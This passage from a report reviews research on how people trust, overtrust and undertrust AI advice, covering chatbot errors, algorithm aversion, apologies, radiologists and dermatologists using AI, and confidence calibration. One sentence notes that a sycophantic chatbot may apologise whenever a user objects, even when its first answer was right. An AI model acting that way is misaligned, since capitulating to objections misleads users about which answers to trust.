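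| ChatGPT and Google (Sun and colleagues) | Looking up health questions | None planted | Stated trust | Higher for ChatGPT |
| Explanations and retrieved passages (*To Believe or Not To Believe*) | Checking AI answers | Known errors in the answers | Decisions | Too much reliance on explanations, and lower accuracy |
| Chatbot, voice assistant and encyclopedia (Anderl and colleagues) | Judging general-knowledge answers | The same in each format | Credibility ratings | People spotted errors best in the encyclopedia |
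| ChatGPT, Wikipedia and plain layouts (Huschens and colleagues) | Reading factual texts | No major errors | Credibility ratings | No difference |
| ChatGPT, forum and article (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero) | Judging health texts | The same in each format | Credibility ratings | False texts: 2.56, 2.83 and 2.17 out of 5 |
| Chatbot and scientist (Greussing and colleagues) | Reading about sunscreen | None | Trust ratings | 5.11 and 5.64 out of 7 |
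| Cockpit aid (Skitka) | Flying a simulator | Six wrong directives | Actions | Students followed 65% |
| GPS (*Royal Majesty*) | Navigating a ship | Wrong position | What the crew did | One accident, no rate |

Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of the wrong advice they were given, Shaw and Nave's ChatGPT users about 80 per cent, and the people choosing SUVs nearly all of it. Judging by these rates, people seem to defer more to language models than to cockpit aids, though comparing rates across studies may be misleading.

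But checking also became harder from one experiment to the next. The students only had to look at a gauge on the same screen, while the ChatGPT users had to solve a puzzle that many people get wrong, and the SUV buyers had to suspect a particular figure and search for it again. People check less when checking takes more effort, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with their mazes, so the results could have come out in the same order even if people had trusted all three tools equally. The experiments also differed in stakes, in how often the tool was wrong and in whether participants chose to consult it.

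To compare the tools themselves, a researcher could give three groups the SUV task and plant the same wrong cargo figure in a chatbot's answer for one group, a web page for another and an expert system's report for the third. The researcher could then measure the share of each group that bought the wrong vehicle.

### What is new about chatbots

Chatbots differ from the older tools in at least four ways that could affect overreliance, though the older tools share some of these features.

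Chatbots show users fewer alternatives than search engines do. A page of search results shows several sources, so a reader may notice that they disagree. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI assistant instead combines web sources into a single answer. An expert system also gives one verdict, and a GPS usually shows one recommended route. The driver can at least compare that route with the road ahead, but someone who asks a chatbot about tax law has nothing similar in view unless she opens its sources.

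Those sources can be wrong too. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports a test by Columbia University's Tow Center in which ChatGPT Search had to identify the sources of quotations. It was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search tools cited the wrong news source 60 per cent of the time. Both tests predate the current products, and identifying a quotation's source is harder than linking to a page the tool has just read. Still, the tests show that a link doesn't always let readers check an answer.

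Chatbots also tailor the answer to the question, and this may change how people ask. In the SUV experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues counted how many vehicles, measurements and calculations each query mentioned, up to a maximum of five. Queries to the language model averaged 3.4 of these, and queries to the search engine averaged 1.8. Most of the people who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted the instructions into the tool. Eleven people asked four or more separate questions, and all of them got correct answers and chose the right vehicle. They may have been more careful in general, but splitting up the question also seems to have kept the model from making the mistake. Tailored answers can therefore make errors more common as well as more persuasive.

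The range of subjects a chatbot covers mainly affects how often people use it. A driver consults a navigation device on a journey, but the same person could ask a chatbot about a rash, a contract and a child's homework in one evening. People can then act on more errors, even if they are no more likely to accept each one. This distinguishes chatbots from GPS and expert systems, but not from search engines, which cover just as wide a range.

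Chatbots have no fixed domain of competence, and this is the feature most likely to set them apart from earlier tools. An expert system for infections can't answer a question about tenancy law, so nobody learns to trust it on that subject. A driver can learn that a navigation device is reliable on motorways and poor on new housing estates. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject in the same fluent style, though its reliability may vary greatly from one subject to another.

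Suppose a man asks a chatbot 50 questions about cooking and gets one wrong answer, then asks ten about tenancy law and gets two wrong answers. The chatbot has been right 95 per cent of the time overall, but 98 per cent of the time on cooking and 80 per cent on tenancy law. If he expects it to be right 95 per cent of the time on everything, he trusts it slightly too little on cooking and too much on tenancy law. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacks functional specificity.

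A user might find it easier to judge what to trust with a search engine, although it covers as many subjects as a chatbot, because each result comes from a named source. The user can trust a housing charity more than a stranger's blog, and trust a recipe site only for recipes. With a chatbot, the subject of the question is often the only clue to how reliable the answer is, and it may not be enough. The film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used gave people little sign that the answers would be less reliable, and the question about the 4Runner looked just like the four before it.

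## Whether users learn to distrust a chatbot after its errors

People who don't know how a chatbot's reliability varies between subjects might find out by using it. Suppose a woman asks when to prune her plum tree, and the chatbot wrongly tells her to do it in winter, when a fungal disease called silver leaf can infect the cuts. To learn from this mistake, she has to get through four steps:

1. She has to notice that the answer was wrong. The tree may not sicken for a year or more, or it may escape the disease.
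2. She has to attribute the problem to the chatbot, not to the weather, the nursery or the way she worded her question.
3. She has to remember the mistake when she next has a question.
4. She has to apply the lesson to the right questions, which probably include pruning other fruit trees but not converting ounces to grams.

Learning from a chatbot's error takes four steps, and a user who got through each one half of the time would learn from only one error in 16. Most experiments test only the later steps, because the researchers tell participants when the AI was wrong.

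### Errors that nobody exposes

Suppose the woman asks 100 questions and the chatbot gets 10 wrong. She eventually learns the truth about 20 of the answers, two of which were wrong. If she judges by those 20, she will correctly estimate the error rate at 10 per cent. But if she assumes the other 80 answers were right because nothing seemed to go wrong, she will count two errors in 100 and estimate it at 2 per cent.

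The errors that users discover aren't a fair sample of the errors a chatbot makes. A user finds out that a recipe is bad the same evening, when the cake doesn't rise, but bad advice about a pension may not cause trouble for 20 years. Users are also more likely to spot mistakes on subjects they already know, where they need a chatbot less.

People who rarely check a chatbot's answers notice fewer of its errors, so they have less reason to start checking. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but participants who never visited an outside website had little chance of discovering this.

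People respond when they learn how the advice turned out. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that trust generally rose as people watched an accurate system perform, but fell after they had trusted the system and it did worse than they would have alone. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected about twice as many wrong answers when they received immediate feedback and a bonus for accuracy.

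### Algorithm aversion

People who see a machine make mistakes can also become too suspicious of it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done from their application data. Three groups began with 15 practice cases and learned the student's true result after each one. One group saw how close their own predictions had come, another saw how close a statistical model's had come, and the third saw both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

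In each of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, a forecasting model outperformed the human forecasters. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They compare a driver who shrugs off having picked a slow route with one who stops trusting a GPS after the same error. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* says this may be because people expect machines to be perfect, so they take any error as a sign that the system is fundamentally inadequate.

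The participants noticed and remembered the model's errors, but they were wrong to reject the model because of them, since the alternative was worse.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that people accept most of a chatbot's wrong answers. A prediction of a student's exact rank is nearly always somewhat off, so participants saw the model miss repeatedly, whereas a chatbot user may not discover any errors. The 2015 paper measured the effect of seeing an algorithm err, but *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that other researchers have cited it as a measure of how often people use algorithms in general.

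Participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can edit every answer, which may make them more forgiving of errors.

### After five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, tested how long the effect of a few bad errors lasts. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could look up the answers. The AI was normally right 70 per cent of the time, and its confidence scores were usually higher when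 it was right. But for one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, with confidence scores of at least 70 per cent.

Over the last 20 answers, people who had seen the five confident mistakes bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had not. By then they judged 90 per cent of the answers correctly, almost as many as the other group (92 per cent). They would have earned more by betting the full 10 cents each time, because a wrong judgment lost only as much as a right one earned. One confident mistake did not significantly reduce people's bets, but three did.

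Participants could bet that an answer was right or that it was wrong, so their bets don't directly measure trust in the AI. Lower bets suggest that they were less sure they could tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

The AI went back to normal after the fifteenth answer, so the participants' caution cost them money. They couldn't have known this at the time, although the 45 normal answers that followed should have reassured them somewhat. The experiment can't show how long such caution would last in ordinary use, since it took less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the reaction.

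### What people will pay for an unreliable tool

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) asked 577 Americans to bid for the use of an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from someone else's instructions and fail at one, three or five of them. They saw a summary of the results, so they didn't have to notice or count the errors themselves.

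They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and wrote instructions for the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Anthis and colleagues report the average bids. The expected values in the table are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the tool's success rate by 50 cents.

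| Error rate participants saw | Average bid | Rough expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People bid less for worse tools, but the drop was too small. The expected value fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, while the average bid fell by only 6 cents. If people could expect the reliable tool to work as well for them as it had in the demonstration, they also bid far too little for it.

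They may have expected the tool to do worse because success now depended on their own instructions. If they thought it would succeed only 60 per cent as often as with the instructions they had seen, the chance to use it would be worth 27, 21 and 15 cents, from the most reliable tool to the least. This would explain the low bid for the reliable tool, but the value would still fall by 12 cents, twice as much as the bids did. It would also mean people bid too much for the worst tool.

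The bidding procedure may explain part of the weak reaction. All three averages are close to 25 cents, the middle of the range, which is where people might bid if they found the procedure confusing or had no firm opinion. (No participant reported being confused.)

If people react this weakly in ordinary use, they won't avoid many errors by using a bad tool less. Suppose the random prices were spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents. People would then use a tool with a 10 per cent error rate for about 54 per cent of the diagrams, and one with a 50 per cent error rate for about 42 per cent. The number of failures per 100 diagrams would rise from about 5 to 21.

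Anthis and colleagues expected people to bid less if the tool had failed on easy diagrams than if it had failed on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are more surprising. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These averages don't show whether people learned the more useful lesson, which was to bid less for the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong.

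### Which questions the lesson applies to

When a chatbot makes errors in one subject, people lose more trust in it on that subject than on others. In another of their experiments, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed mathematics questions with trivia and had the AI make confident mistakes on only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. Losing some trust in the AI on the other subject is sensible if the same fault could affect both, but participants had little basis for judging how much to lose.

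Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such responses across 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic. When they paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate.

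The researchers then trained a program on the responses to predict when people would change their minds. For random pairs of questions, it predicted a change 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. This suggests that people learn more readily from seeing a chatbot fail than from seeing it succeed.

Seeing a chatbot answer correctly can also lead users to trust it too much. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, solved a problem about consumer spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. This inference would be reasonable about a person, since someone who can solve economics problems can usually do basic arithmetic.

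A more capable model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A student who correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions and get only right answers. If she sees the second model solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all three kinds, and asks it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

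The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The researchers compared eight models by how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. For users who wanted to be 99 per cent sure, it came last, but its score of 0.379 was very close to the best model's 0.392. The researchers also took these expectations from the program's predictions, not directly from people, and all eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

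### Following a robot that had already gone wrong

Some people rely on a system again soon after learning of its errors. The lawyer in the New York trademark case filed two more documents with false citations after the court had challenged his first. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a staged fire in which the university's roboticists saw people rely on a robot soon after it had made errors.

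Researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, and had each follow a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

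The volunteers followed the robot no matter how badly it had performed earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture in the way. In previous tests in a virtual building, however, people had not followed a robot that had made mistakes.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. *The Development of Overtrust*, a paper on how people interact with robots, adds that danger may lead people to shift responsibility onto the machine. This would fit Skitka's finding that students made more errors when they felt the cockpit aid had taken over responsibility.

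But the volunteers may have had good reasons to follow the robot. A robot that can't find a conference room may still be able to find the fire exits, particularly if it is labeled as an emergency guide. It usually pointed to a real exit, so following it was not clearly a mistake. Some volunteers may also have assumed that a university wouldn't let its own robot lead them into danger.

Ayanna Howard, one of the roboticists, later argued in MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust — Too Much?* that people overtrust technology because they believe it usually works, and that they rarely undertrust it. The robot study alone can't support such a broad claim, and the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues are evidence against it.

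### Apologies, corrections and trust that isn't deserved

Chatbots often apologise for mistakes, and the apology may affect what users learn from the mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a chatbot got a booking time wrong, gave sexist career advice or invented an academic reference. In each one, a fictional user spotted the problem, and the chatbot apologised and corrected itself. Participants chose between a bare apology, one that explained the error and one that expressed sympathy.

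Participants generally preferred explanations, though they favoured sympathy after the sexist advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference. They also said they would be more willing to trust the chatbot again after the wrong booking time than after the other two mistakes. This seems sensible, because confusion over time zones is a narrow fault, while a chatbot that invents one reference may well invent others.

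The explanation for the invented reference should make Alice more suspicious. In the script, the chatbot tells her that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, then offers another reference, and she simply thanks it. The second reference is real, but the explanation gives her no reason to think so.

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, measured trust after an actual conversation. Their 120 participants chatted with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim.

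| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief in the false claim | Drew's trustworthiness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 points | 5.59 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 points | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 points | 4.76 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but the group that saw Drew correct itself trusted it more than the other groups did. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but they have no credibility rating from before the correction, so they can't tell whether it fell.

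The extra trust was not deserved, because the researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction, and Drew was equally reliable in every group. One participant took the correction as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources", but correcting one claim in a conversation doesn't usually change the underlying model. Participants didn't know about the script, though, and could reasonably treat a voluntary correction as some evidence that Drew could catch its own mistakes.

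How much trust a self-correcting chatbot deserves depends on the share of its errors it catches. Suppose two chatbots each make 10 errors per 100 answers, and one corrects eight of them before the user acts while the other corrects only one. A user who has seen one correction can't tell which chatbot she has, because she doesn't see the errors it misses.

A correction that follows a complaint is even weaker evidence, because a sycophantic chatbot may apologise whenever a user objects, including when its first answer was right.

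Trust is easier to justify when the system has demonstrably improved. Sen and Lee cite research in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore people's trust in a robot after it failed repeatedly. Showing people that the robot now performed better raised their trust above its original level.

### Practising on known errors

Employers could help staff through the first two steps by training them on errors they would otherwise never discover. For example, a hospital could show its pharmacists a mix of right and wrong doses from the prescribing program, ask them to judge each one, and then tell them which were wrong.

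Showing people errors may not be enough by itself. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who first saw three wrong figures were not noticeably better at catching later ones. Feedback after each answer looks more promising, given Shaw and Nave's results, but they combined it with financial incentives and tested it within a single session.

Training with many errors could also make people too suspicious. If three in ten of the practice doses are wrong, pharmacists may expect a similar error rate from a program that gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. But if the practice matched the true rate, they would have to review about 1,000 doses to see one mistake. The hospital could instead tell them the true rate and use the planted errors to teach them what a wrong dose looks like.

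The lessons users learn from a chatbot's errors also go out of date when developers replace the model. Someone who learned from Step 3.5 Flash not to trust chatbots about small details in films would be too suspicious of GPT-5.5, which often got most of Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions right.

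## When people rely on AI too little

A pharmacist who has stopped reading her program's alarms carefully may dismiss a correct one, and the patient takes two drugs that are dangerous together. The formula for expected harm omits this patient's harm because it counts only wrong outputs that take effect.

If people often reject correct advice from AI, then overtrust is only half of the problem, and telling people to trust AI less could hurt some of them. The best evidence for this objection comes from experiments in which people with an AI's help did worse than the AI would have done alone.

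### When the AI is better alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences in Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that studies with different scoring systems can be compared. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people without it, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

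The average hides two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
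| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Anyone who had followed the AI on every hotel review would have scored 73 per cent. The participants averaged 69, so departing from its advice must have lost them more right answers than it gained. With the birds, departing from the advice raised scores by 17 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though they did not test this.

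Newer systems show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

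### Radiologists who moved too little and too far

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined why people fail to benefit from a better adviser, which an average can't show. In their experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists.

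The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the estimates into account, as the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with confidence that a disease was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how the radiologists combined the two sources with this equation:

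log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own view

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view a weight of 0.88, while an ideal judge would give each a weight of 1. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 20 per cent, while the AI puts it at 40 per cent. If the two judgments were independent, she should raise her estimate to 60 per cent. With the weights above, she would raise it to only about 32 per cent. But if the AI has only picked up the same shadow, its estimate adds no new information and she should stay at 20 per cent. Moving to 32 per cent would then be too far, even though she gives the AI's evidence too little weight.

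This overlap does not seem to fully justify the low weight radiologists gave the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only what the AI added to the radiologist's own reading, they estimated that radiologists still gave it a weight of only 0.53, about half what they gave their own view. This version of the equation fitted the data less well, however. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's estimates with their own readings better, a hospital should send most cases either to a radiologist or to the AI, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

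### Doctors who got little from a chatbot

A well-known trial of a chatbot is weaker evidence that people reject good advice. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

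The median score was 76 per cent with the chatbot and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Many of the doctors may not have seen an answer as good as the one the researchers got. The chatbot scored 92 per cent with instructions that the researchers had refined through repeated testing, while the doctors wrote their own. Of the 25 doctors in the chatbot group, 16 had previously used it less than once a month or never. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations, including that the doctors dismissed correct suggestions.

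The same model can also help doctors with other work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors deciding how to manage patients' care, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it.

### Preferring an algorithm and still underusing it

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight, and could revise their guess. On average, people moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30 per cent if they thought it came from other participants. The preference for algorithms also appeared when people predicted song rankings and romantic attraction. The researchers had asked 119 academics to predict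 the result of the romance experiment, and on average the academics expected the opposite.

Although the label alone made people more willing to accept advice, another of the experiments, with 671 people, found that they gave an algorithm's advice too little weight, which counts against a general claim of overtrust. Some participants received advice from one randomly chosen person, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on the guesses of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved about halfway towards the single person's estimate and almost all the way towards the algorithm's. They moved 24 per cent of the way towards the person's and 34 per cent towards the algorithm's, so they preferred the algorithm but fell much further short of using it properly.

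In one comparison, experts relied on algorithmic advice less than other people did. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 70 national security professionals and 301 online workers. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the online workers. The comparison used only three forecasts, though, and the advice on one was badly wrong, giving a 12 per cent chance to an event that happened.

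### What people say and what they do

Stated trust was also a poor guide to behaviour among Agarwal's radiologists. Only 16 per cent said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate, but as a group they gave its evidence about a third of the weight they gave their own view.

Whether people say they prefer a human or an AI also depends on what they are told about how well each performs. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge had concluded that patients always prefer a human to an AI for medical care. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* and found this preference only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When patients knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred it. People's willingness to use algorithms also depends on the subject. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) contrast people's reluctance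 to use them in medicine with the more than one billion people who navigate with Google Maps.

People's use of AI can rise while their stated trust in it falls. One reason is that a tool can save time without being very reliable. Suppose a programmer needs 30 minutes to write a piece of code herself. A chatbot produces a draft at once, and she takes five minutes to check it. She saves 25 minutes if the draft is right, and loses only five if it is wrong and she has to write her own.

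| Chance that the draft is right | Average time with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 11 minutes |
| 50% | 20 minutes |

If she lowers her estimate of its reliability from 90 to 80 per cent, she still has every reason to use it. She saves time as long as more than one draft in six is right. She may use it more than before because she has found more tasks where checking is quick. (The sum assumes that her check catches every error.)

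The mix of users can also change. Suppose 80 of a tool's first 100 users trust it. The next year 200 more people start using it, perhaps because their employers require it, and 100 of the new users trust it. The share who trust it falls from 80 to 60 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and three times as many people use the tool.

A fall in stated trust is therefore weak evidence that overreliance is falling. If the programmer asks for three times as many drafts, she has to cut the share of wrong ones she accepts by two-thirds to accept no more of them than before.

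### Both mistakes in the same doctors

An experiment with a newer model shows how people can rely on AI too much and too little in the same session. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from an assistant built on Llama-4 Scout and the passages it cited from medical sources. They judged whether each source supported the assistant's answer and could then change their own answer.

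Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. From the published counts, the assistant alone would have scored about 87.5, so this is another case where the combination beat the person but not the AI. The doctors' remaining difficulty lay in the questions on which only one of the two was right at first:

| | Cases | Doctor right in the end | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) | 61 |
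| Only the doctor right | 48 | 31 (64.6%) | 17 |

The two percentages are the doctors' RAIR and RSR. The doctors rejected right advice and gave in to wrong advice at almost the same rate, a little over a third of the time. Underreliance caused more than three times as many wrong answers as overreliance only because the assistant was right far more often than the doctors when the two disagreed. With a worse assistant, the same habits would have made overreliance the bigger problem.

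The doctors' judgments about the sources help to explain both mistakes. They adopted 77 per cent of the assistant's correct advice when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34 per cent when they saw no support. But apparent support also made wrong advice more persuasive. When the doctors were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in only eight of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the assistant's, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no support.

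Looking for support was a reasonable strategy, because the assistant was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the sources found support, and on 66 per cent of the rest. The strategy failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

The last two groups are small, and doctors already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it in the sources. Chanda and colleagues also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the corrections may have come from looking at the question again.

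### What a general warning would do

If a warning made these doctors 10 percentage points less likely to adopt the assistant's answer in a disagreement, whether that answer was right or wrong, they would miss about 17 more of the assistant's 171 right answers and keep about five more of their own 48 right answers. The warning would reduce overreliance but leave them with about 12 more wrong answers.

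With these numbers, it could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least 3.6 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true if accepting the wrong answer led to a dangerous operation, while rejecting the right one only meant missing out on a better skin cream. But rejecting a right answer can also be the more harmful mistake, as it is for the pharmacist who ignores a correct warning about two drugs.

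The same warning would help people whose AI is usually wrong when they disagree with it. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study would have done better to reject almost everything the model told them about films, because it got nearly all of the questions wrong. But someone who hears only that AI is unreliable doesn't know whether her situation is like theirs or like the dermatologists'.

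Flawed AI can cause harm even if people accept only some of its wrong outputs, as the dermatologists did in the 17 cases where they gave up a right answer. Many people would conclude that everyone should trust AI less, which helps only if the errors people would then catch outweigh the good advice they would reject. For these doctors, the errors wouldn't outweigh the good advice unless accepting an error is much more harmful than rejecting good advice. If they instead learned to keep five more of their own right answers without rejecting any more good advice, they would get five more cases right.

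## Making stated confidence match accuracy

The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' experiment needed to know which of the assistant's answers to doubt, and a general warning about AI would not have told them. A stated confidence level for each answer might have helped, as long as it was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Confidence can mean three things here. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers can use these to calculate the probability it gives its own answer, called its internal probability. Its stated confidence is what its words convey, such as "I'm sure" or "possibly". The reader's confidence is how likely the reader then thinks the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how much these can differ with an example in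 which a model gives its answer an internal probability of 46 per cent, explains it without any sign of doubt, and leaves the reader 95 per cent sure.

Confidence of any kind is calibrated if it matches accuracy. Of 100 answers given at 80 per cent confidence, 80 should be right. If only 60 are right, the confidence is 20 points too high.

Good calibration doesn't by itself help anyone find the wrong answers. Suppose two chatbots each get 80 of 100 answers right. The first gives its confidence as 80 per cent every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from this which 20 answers are wrong. The second gives 98 per cent for 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 62 per cent for the other 50, of which 31 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but 19 of its 20 errors are among its lower-confidence answers.

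Researchers call this second ability discrimination. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The first chatbot scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second scores 0.78.

### What readers make of an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

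| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (0 is perfect)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Discrimination (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
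| Readers, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities distinguished the two fairly well. Readers were also much worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mostly because the readers were too confident, but the gap was small for GPT-4o.

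Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies were about nine words. Readers' score for telling right from wrong, called discrimination, was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies. A chatbot could therefore get more of its wrong answers accepted just by writing more.

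Steyvers and colleagues tested whether better wording would help by having the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' internal probability. Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, the gap between the readers' and the models' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones shrank by about one-third to two-thirds.

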